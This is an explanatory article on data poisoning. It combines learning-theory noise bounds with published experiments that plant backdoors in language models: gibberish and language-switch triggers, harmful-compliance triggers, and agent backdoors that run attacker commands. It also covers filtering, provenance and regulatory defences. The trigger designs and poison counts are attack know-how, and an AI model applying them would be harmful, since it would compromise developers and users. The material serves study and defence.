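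Seeing the learner's random numbers in advance doesn't help the attacker if the learner uses them carefully. Suppose the learner would predict repayment with probability 60% on the clean file, and the attacker can lower this to 55%. The learner can draw one random number between 0 and 100 and predict repayment if it is below 60 on the clean file, or below 55 on the poisoned one. The attack then changes the prediction only if the number falls between 55 and 60. An attacker who sees the number knows whether the attack will work but can't make it work more often.

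The theorem describes how the error grows but is of little use as a practical guarantee. Its upper bound on the excess error is 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), which falls below 50% only when dη is less than about one in a million. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, so the true constant could be much smaller than 36.

### Attacks that use only correct labels

Some targeted attacks add only correctly labeled examples. In 2021 Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke, Jian Qian and Han Shao studied an attacker who can add any number of such examples to the training set. The attacker can choose the inputs freely, so they needn't resemble draws from D.

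A correctly labelled training example can still cause a wrong prediction. Suppose that the true cut-off is 620, the highest-scoring defaulter on file has 600 points, and the lowest-scoring repayer has 630. A lender who sets the cut-off at the midpoint of those two scores, 615, correctly refuses an applicant with 612 points. If the attacker adds a genuine repayer with 620 points, the midpoint falls to 610 and the lender accepts the applicant, who then defaults.

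The damage here is limited because only applicants who score between 600 and 630 are at risk, and that gap shrinks as the lender collects more data. Other classes offer less protection. According to Gao and colleagues, the work by Blum and colleagues, which Hanneke and colleagues also discuss, contains both positive and negative results about which classes remain learnable. Gao and colleagues also cite 2018 experiments in which Ali Shafahi and colleagues found that neural networks can be very vulnerable to targeted attacks that use correctly labeled examples.

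Checking labels doesn't defend against such an attack. Partition and vote doesn't help either if the attacker can add an unlimited number of examples, since the attacker can then put some in every block.

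## Why a few hundred documents can change a large language model

In the noise models, an attacker's strength is the share of the data he controls, and researchers who poisoned language models used to measure it the same way. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share is 260 million tokens, or tens of thousands of long web pages. If an attacker always needs a fixed share, a larger model should be harder to poison, because it trains on more text.

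In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They kept the number of poisoned documents the same while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens.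 They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish after it. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, researchers can measure this behaviour straight after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

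To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

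With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The team tested no number in between, so the threshold may be lower than 250. Anthropic's charts suggest that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after 150 to 250. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it seems to have needed slightly fewer poisoned documents.

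In this comparison, the models grow along with their training sets. A larger model may learn more from each document, which could hide a real effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text avoid this problem because the model size stays the same. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is good evidence that dilution matters little, though only over a fourfold range of training data.

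### Changing the share and the order

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoned shares, from 0.1% to 5%, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from a published copy saved halfway through and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack was about equally successful at every share.

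A language model trains on its data in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than 50 spread over many.

They also started from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and just before the end. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches of only poisoned text, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference.

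Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The team also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service. A success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to the curves the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, a training set 100 times larger requires only about three to five more poisoned examples, but they warn that other formulas would fit the same results.

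The order of examples and the training settings mattered more in fine-tuning. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. They mostly failed when they all came first, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90.

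### A noise rate of 0.00016%

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. In the largest run, that gives a noise rate of

η = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

which is 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000.

Malicious noise fits this attack better than nasty noise does, because the attacker adds documents without choosing any to remove. The limit for fixed answers, η/(1 − η), is then also 0.00016%. Under nasty noise, the limit would be 2η, or 0.00032%. If these limits applied to a language model, the attacker could cause only about one extra error in several hundred thousand predictions, but the 13-billion-parameter model writes nonsense when someone types the trigger.

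These facts don't conflict, because the limits apply only to the average error on draws from D. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so a model can fail every time the trigger appears with almost no effect on its average error. The attacker can put the trigger into a prompt or a web page that the model will read. That input is not a draw from D, so the guarantees of PAC learning don't cover it.

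The available measurements are consistent with this limit. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. These tests are far too coarse to detect a change of 0.00016%, so they can't confirm the limit, but a developer who relied on them would not notice the poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also treats overall quality separately from backdoors. It analyses how a model's overall quality on clean text declines as the poisoned share rises, and leaves the number of documents needed for a backdoor to other work.

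### Why more clean text doesn't outvote the poison

The noise models may also explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The explanation below is an inference from the theory, and Souly and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose the fraud ring plants three records with its odd spelling of an employer's name. The applicants have credit scores around 400, but all three records are labelled "repaid". No genuine record contains the spelling. The true cut-off does not fit the three records, while a rule with an exception for the spelling fits the entire file. ERM therefore selects the rule with the exception, if the class of rules includes it. If the lender collects a million records instead of 10,000, three false ones are still enough, although their share falls from 0.03% to 0.0003%.

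The attack on taxi drivers, by contrast, requires falsifying a fixed share of the file, because every genuine taxi driver who repaid is evidence against the false rule. With 190 taxi drivers in a file of 10,000, the bureau had to falsify 96 labels. A file of a million would contain about 19,000 taxi drivers, and the bureau would have to falsify more than 9,500 labels. When an attacker uses a trigger that never occurs in clean data, no genuine examples contradict the false rule.

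This explanation predicts that the number of poisoned documents required will grow with the training set if the trigger is a common phrase that clean text uses in ordinary ways. The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues don't test this prediction, because both of their triggers are strings that hardly anyone would write.

The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in small models are harder to explain this way. Those preferences had no trigger, and a larger training set contains more ordinary text about both companies, so the poisoned share of the data should have mattered. But a model with 65 million parameters shifted by 9.5 percentage points after about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and one with 709 million parameters shifted by 11.1 points after about 284,000, even though poisoned text made up a tenth as large a share of its data. Perhaps ordinary text rarely compares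 the two companies directly, or perhaps the larger model learned more from each example.

### How language models depart from the theory

To change the result of the lender's ERM, an attacker needs only one record more than the evidence on the other side, whereas changing the language models took between 100 and 250 documents. Part of the reason is that developers don't train language models by ERM, where the order of the records doesn't matter. Training adjusts a language model in many small steps, and the result depends on the learning rate, how the poison is spread out and what comes after it. Developers then train the model further on other data, so the finished model isn't the best fit to any single file.

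In pretraining, each prediction of the next token is a training example, and these examples aren't independent because the 420,000 poisoned tokens are grouped into 250 documents. An attacker who put the same number of tokens in one document would have the same noise rate but probably much less success, if the model does need many separate adjustments.

In the theory, the class of rules stays fixed as the data grow, but developers build larger models as they collect more text. A larger model has a richer class of rules, which can more easily include an exception for a strange string. The richer class also makes the bounds for targeted poisoning useless. At this noise rate, the guarantee of 42dη exceeds 100% once the VC dimension d passes about 15,000, and the VC dimension of a network with 13 billion parameters is almost certainly far larger.

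A loan record has one correct label out of two, and an error rate counts each wrong label once, however bad the mistake is. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, and a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on those probabilities and has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can raise it a great deal.

### More fine-tuning experiments in 2026

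*SilentCall* (2026) tests whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set, using 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent, a model that can operate other software, issue a hidden call to one of its tools. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the training set. It often did with about 1,000 or more. Grouping the runs by share revealed no steady trend.

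The number of poisoned examples mattered again, but it was more than ten times the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch to German. The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden in these runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also showed the planted behaviour without the trigger. A larger clean data set may therefore help an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

Two other papers support the same conclusion on a smaller scale. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tests an attack meant to make the model reveal its other training examples, and finds that 100 poisoned examples remain about equally effective as the training set grows from 2,500 to 10,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) finds that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 needs considerably fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter version.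 The tests on the larger model used at most 50 poisoned examples, with only one run at each of the higher counts.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which measures how often fine-tuned models respond in German, provides the clearest counter-evidence. With the size of the training set fixed, the rate rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. In one run, training on 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones produced German in 92% of responses. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced it in at most 4%, and training on 5,000 alone produced none, even with as many training steps as the largest mixture received.

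Clean data strengthened this attack up to a point, but when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it again. The number of poisoned examples therefore can't be all that matters. The experiments also suggest a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples, but only for batches of 128, and the minimum seems to change with the batch size. The noise models have no counterpart to the attack's failure when all the data is poisoned. In those models, controlling a larger share of the data never hurts the attacker, because he can always use the surplus to send clean examples.

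### A backdoor that runs commands

The 2025 experiment made models write gibberish, which is a nuisance, but left open whether so few documents could plant something dangerous. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that lets the attacker control what happens next on the user's machine.

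The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned only the pretraining text. Each model then went through three stages of training with clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks as an agent. One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type without any help from the attacker.

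With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. In a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

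But 0.1% here is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer, mostly with less training text for the smaller models. The table gives the success rates for the rare string, again with 32 attempts per prompt and after all the later training.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
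| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The file-path trigger also failed with 250 documents at all three sizes, so that number was not enough for this behaviour in any of the five runs that used it. The results for 50,000 documents don't support a constant number or a constant share, since the middle-sized model did far better than the other two. However, each figure comes from a single run, and identical settings gave very different results elsewhere in the study. With 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at rates between 24% and 84%.

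It isn't clear why this backdoor takes so many more documents. The behaviour is more complicated than producing gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after three stages of training beyond pretraining, whereas the 250-document result comes from models that had only been pretrained.

### Later training, larger models and access to the data

Souly and colleagues ran only a simplified test of whether their backdoors would survive safety training. They took models that had learned to switch to German and fine-tuned them on examples that taught them to answer in English. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30% after 100 examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and close to zero after 2,000 for Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to correct. The file-path backdoor in the agents was much more durable. It succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first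 stage of later training and 92.7% after the last.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the size of the leading commercial ones. In the agents, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, even though all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. But clean fine-tuning removed more of the planted brand preferences from larger models than from smaller ones. Whether size helps attackers may therefore depend on what they plant, and results at 4 billion parameters are not enough to predict the outcome at hundreds of billions.

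In all of these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training set, whereas an outsider would first have to get it past a developer's data selection. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone who plants comments on websites would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 of them into the training data. They also tested synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages before another model trains on them. The rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about brands.

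Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting poisoned documents into the training set, so needing only a few helps him less than it seems to. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer. One long page might not work as well as many separate documents, though, since there was some sign in the Pythia experiments that a model learns less from poison that arrives all at once.

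## Filtering poisoned data before training

Developers can also look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. They seldom know what the poison looks like, but they may know some statistics of clean data, such as an average. A filter computes one of these statistics on the training set and compares it with the value for clean data. If the two are too far apart, the filter removes the examples that contribute most to the difference. It repeats this with other statistics until the training set passes every test.

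### A thousand false incomes

The lender might rescale applicants' incomes so that genuine ones follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the genuine incomes then average 1. If the file has 9,000 genuine records and 1,000 false ones that all list an income of 5, the average square rises to 3.4, so the lender knows that something is wrong.

The lender can decide which records to remove by comparing the file with a trusted sample of incomes, which needs no labels. In a clean file of 10,000 records, about 909 incomes would be more than 1.69 away from the average. This file has 1,818, twice as many. Removing them all eliminates the 1,000 false records but also 818 genuine ones. A more cautious lender might remove records only where the file has ten times as many as a clean file would. The cut-off then rises to 2.54, and the filter removes the same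 1,000 false records but only 99 genuine ones.

Let R be the required ratio, here 2 or 10. A suitable cut-off must exist if the file's average is more than R times the clean average. The average of a positive quantity depends only on the share of records beyond each possible cut-off, so if the file had less than R times the clean share beyond every cut-off, its average would also be less than R times the clean average.

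A filter that tests only one statistic can miss poisoned data. An attacker could invent applicants whose incomes and debts look ordinary separately, but make every applicant with a high income also have a high debt. The average of income multiplied by debt would reveal them, so a good filter also has to test products of inputs.

### Why each round must remove more poison than clean data

A filter that discards genuine records does some of the attacker's work for him. Suppose that the credit bureau has replaced 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 original records. After filtering and training, the lender's rule may be wrong about three groups of original records:

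- Genuine records that are still in the file. The true rule disagrees only with the false records that remain, so a rule that fits the file as well as the true one makes at most that many errors here.
- Genuine records that the filter removed.
- The 1,000 records that the bureau replaced.

Without a filter, the worst case is 1,000 + 0 + 1,000 = 2,000 errors, which is the 2η limit. Each false record the filter removes lowers this total by one, and each genuine record it removes raises it by one. If the filter removes 600 false records and 500 genuine ones, the total falls to 400 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,900. If it removes 600 false records and 900 genuine ones, the total rises to 2,300, which is worse for the lender than having no filter.

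The ratio R limits the share of genuine records among those removed. The genuine records come from the same distribution as the trusted sample, so beyond any cut-off the file has at most about as many of them as a clean file would. If the file has R times that many records beyond the cut-off, at most about 1/R of them are genuine. With R at 2, at least about half of the records removed in each round are poison, and with a higher R, poison is the clear majority.

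### Iterative filtering and polynomial regression

In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) used such a filter to make polynomial regression, an efficient learning method, work under nasty noise that would otherwise make it fail. Polynomial regression fits a polynomial to labels written as −1 and +1. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, and its degree is the largest number of inputs in any one product.

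Researchers already knew that polynomial regression can work despite false labels. False inputs are a bigger problem because polynomials grow quickly. A polynomial of degree three might stay close to −1 or +1 for ordinary applicants but reach a billion for a fake applicant whose income is a thousand times too high. A single record like this can make the right polynomial fit the training data worse than a wrong one.

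The whole algorithm, for polynomials of degree up to ℓ, runs as follows:

1. Draw a reference set of unlabelled inputs from the clean distribution.
2. Consider every polynomial of degree up to 2ℓ whose average size on the reference set is tiny and whose average square is not too large. These are the statistics that clean data must keep small.
3. Remove any example on which one of these polynomials takes an extreme value.
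4. Find the polynomial with the highest average on the examples that remain. If this average is small enough, go to step 6.
5. Find the lowest cut-off beyond which the file has at least R times the reference set's share of examples, plus a small margin. Remove everything beyond it and return to step 4. For nasty noise, R is 2.
6. Fit a polynomial of degree up to ℓ to the remaining examples by minimising the average distance between its value and the label.
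7. Predict +1 when the fitted polynomial is above a cut-off and −1 otherwise, choosing the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on the remaining examples.

Step 4 involves infinitely many polynomials, but the conditions on them are convex, so standard optimisation can find the worst one without trying them all. The filter doesn't use the labels. Every round removes at least one example, so the filter eventually stops.

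Step 2 doubles the degree so that the filter can limit the size of p, the polynomial that the learner would like to find. On clean data, p is nearly always close to −1 or +1, so p² − 1 is close to zero. The learner doesn't know p, but p² − 1 has degree at most 2ℓ, so the filter tests it. Once the file passes, p can't be very large on many of the remaining examples. Each false example that survives then does about as much harm as an ordinary wrong label, which regression can tolerate.

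### What the learner must know about clean data

Klivans and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error under nasty noise is at most 2η + ε, even if the learner doesn't know η. This is the best possible guarantee for fixed answers. ERM already achieves it, but the filter lets a learner do so without searching through every rule.

The result covers any class of rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well on the clean distribution. One such class requires an applicant to pass k separate tests, each of which compares a weighted sum of the applicant's details with a cut-off. Theorists call these rules intersections of k halfspaces. For v details that follow bell curves, the running time is about

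v^(log k / ε⁸),

ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponent. An earlier method had k⁶/ε⁴ in the exponent and guaranteed only 4η + ε. The improvement is enormous when there are many tests, but the new algorithm is still far from practical. With ε at 0.1, 1/ε⁸ is 100 million, and no computer could carry out 20^100,000,000 steps. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows, and a real filter would have to use far fewer statistics.

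The learner also needs the reference set, and the clean distribution must be hypercontractive, which means no low-degree polynomial often takes values far above its average size. Normal distributions meet this condition, but raw incomes probably don't, because a few people earn thousands of times more than most. A lender could use the logarithm of income instead.

The theorem does not cover the secret-key classes of Blanc and colleagues, which no efficient algorithm can learn under nasty noise. If a low-degree polynomial could predict the pseudorandom labels, an efficient algorithm could distinguish those labels from truly random ones.

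### When false records outnumber genuine ones

In heavy contamination, the attacker may add more records than the genuine file contains but can't remove any genuine ones. Let Q be the size of the final file divided by the number of genuine records. If the lender has 10,000 genuine records and the attacker adds 20,000, Q is 3.

Klivans and colleagues bound the learner's error by

Q · opt_total + ε,

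where opt_total is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on the whole file, poison included. If the best rule is wrong about 600 of the 30,000 records, opt_total is 2% and the bound is 6%, plus ε. All 600 of those errors might be on genuine records, and 600 out of 10,000 is 6%. For any class with at least two meaningfully different rules, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt_total.

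The guarantee is useful when the added records are unrepresentative but mostly consistent with one rule, as records from lenders in other countries might be. It is useless against an attacker who contradicts the genuine records wholesale, because the bound is 100% if every rule is wrong about at least 10,000 of the 30,000 records.

The algorithm is the same except that R rises to 2Q/ε. With Q at 3 and ε at 5%, R is 120. Even if the filter discarded all 30,000 records in its repeated rounds, at most 250 of them would be genuine under the theorem, apart from a small allowance for chance and for step 3. The class must also meet a stricter condition. Each rule needs one polynomial that always stays above it and another that always stays below it, with a small average gap between them. A polynomial that is close to the rule most of the time isn't enough, because the attacker can add many records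 where the two differ.

### Outlier removal in practice

Practical filters usually look for examples that seem out of place. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies this kind of filtering as a defence applied before training. Other defences select reliable examples during training, or use a small clean dataset after training to detect a poisoned model or correct its behaviour.

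Many practical filters have no reference set, so they compare each example with the rest of the training data. The attacker's examples therefore help define what counts as normal. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that attackers who plan for common filters can defeat them.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. The detectors in the study of crowdsourced fine-tuning did poorly too, as did the web filters that Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested. Those web filters were designed to judge quality, so their failure is weaker evidence about defences built to detect poisoning.

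Even the filter with a proof isn't guaranteed to catch the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model. They made up 0.00016% of the training text. The filter stops when no statistic is off by more than a tolerance that depends on ε, and this little poison may never push a statistic past that tolerance. Lowering ε to 0.00016% would require a reference set of more than 10^34 examples, since the number the proof requires grows with 1/ε⁶. The theorem also limits only average error, which a backdoor hardly affects.

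### Withheld records and perfect imitations

A filter can only delete records, so if the bureau has withheld every seasonal worker's record, filtering cannot restore them. This is why the 1,000 replaced records count in full in the tally above. Klivans and colleagues exclude unlimited removal from their heavy contamination model for a similar reason, since it changes the task to learning from a truncated sample, which is a different problem.

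A filter also cannot reject poison that looks exactly like clean data. Klivans and colleagues give an extreme case that applies to a lender who asks each applicant 100 yes-or-no questions. Every pattern of answers is equally likely, and either all applicants repay or all default. The attacker adds 10,000 false records to 10,000 genuine ones, drawing the false records' answers from the same distribution but giving them the opposite label.

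Every input now looks normal, and the two halves of the file are interchangeable. Checking for inconsistencies doesn't help the learner either. Its class contains all monotone rules, under which changing an answer from "no" to "yes" can never turn a predicted repayment into a default. Two records can conflict under such a rule only if one applicant answered "yes" to every question that the other did. Among 20,000 random applicants, the chance that any such pair exists is less than 1 in 7,000. Some monotone rule therefore almost certainly fits the entire file, but the learner can only guess whether everyone repays.

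### What trusted data adds

One trusted record with a verified outcome would settle that case. Earlier research on heavily contaminated data often relied on a small trusted sample for this reason, or let the learner return several candidate answers, only one of which had to be good.

Trusted labels also break the ties that limit a learner under nasty noise. When the bureau makes the outcomes of a group that is 20% of applicants look like coin tosses, more records from the bureau don't help. But 20 trusted records chosen at random have about a 99% chance of including someone from the group. For a group of 1%, the lender would need about 460 for the same chance. Learning a cut-off to within 1% from trusted records alone would take about 1,150, so for such a simple class of rules, using the poisoned file only partly reduces the number of trusted records needed. The reduction is larger for richer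 classes, because choosing between two rules takes far fewer records than learning one from scratch.

Trusted inputs without labels can show that a group is missing. Blanc proved that having them lowers the limit for randomised predictions from 1.5η to η. The lender still has to find out from another source whether seasonal workers repay.

All of this assumes that the trusted data is up to date and that the attacker can't reach it. If the data predates a recession, a filter may treat records of newly unemployed people as poison and remove the records that the lender most needs.

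### Records of origin

Two identical records can come from different sources. If the lender learns that criminals have taken over one broker's account, it can delete everything that account sent, including false records that no filter could recognise from their contents. It can also compare contributors with one another, as the hospitals did.

The most detailed official advice on keeping such records is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and counterpart agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend a cryptographically signed database that logs every change and prevents anyone from erasing earlier entries. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

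A log like this would expose a bureau that deleted seasonal workers' records after sending them to the lender, but not one that left them out from the start. Similarly, a signature proves who sent a record and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest broker can sign a false record.

### What the security agencies recommend

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the guidance's intended readers. NSA, CISA and FBI ask these organisations to run anomaly detection before training and to clean the data again before any process that adjusts a model's parameters. But they also describe filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods isn't yet practical. They want suppliers of data and models to disclose how they filter and to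 provide test results.

One proposed filter for data crawled from the web accepts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. However, the filter discards accurate captions that appear only once, and it fails if a developer counts sites that share one source as independent.

In May 2025, the agencies also suggested adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided that there are few of them. This advice looks weaker now, because Souly and colleagues found in experiments published five months later that dilution made little difference to their backdoors.

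The table matches these measures, and the others in this section, to the powers they take from an attacker.

| Measure | Power it limits | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check at download | Replacing data after publication | Make the check discard clean data by altering it |
| Signed log of changes | Altering or deleting stored data unnoticed | Send false data or withhold data from the start |
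| Filtering with a reference set | Adding inputs unlike clean data | Put false labels on ordinary inputs |
| Trusted unlabelled inputs | Hiding the absence of a group | Falsify labels |
| Small trusted labelled sample | Falsifying the labels of a large group | Target a small group or one person |
| Comparing contributors | Sending data unlike the honest majority's | Open many accounts |
| Agreement across websites | Adding data through a few sites | Control many sites |
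| Voting among models trained on separate data | Affecting every model with one false example | Spread poison across many parts of the data |

The agencies recommend voting among several models but don't say that each should train on separate data. If all the models train on the same poisoned file, they may all make the same mistake.

### Articles 10 and 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. The lender's classifier would probably count as high-risk, since Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

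Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Providers must also manage how they collect data and where it comes from, as INNOQ's *Chapter III* sets out, and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act. These duties cover both false and withheld records, whether or not anyone intended harm.

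The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address data and model poisoning. The rule clearly covers an outsider who tampers with the data file, but less obviously covers a credit bureau with a contract to supply it. Article 10 may therefore matter more to a lender that distrusts its supplier.

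Neither article applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed both, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its version of October 2026, gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

According to Legal 500, a system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose language models and has required providers to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025.

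The postponement is partly due to delays in writing the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. According to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026, and the others were still in development. A lender therefore can't yet use a harmonised standard to check how much filtering or what proof of origin would satisfy the law.
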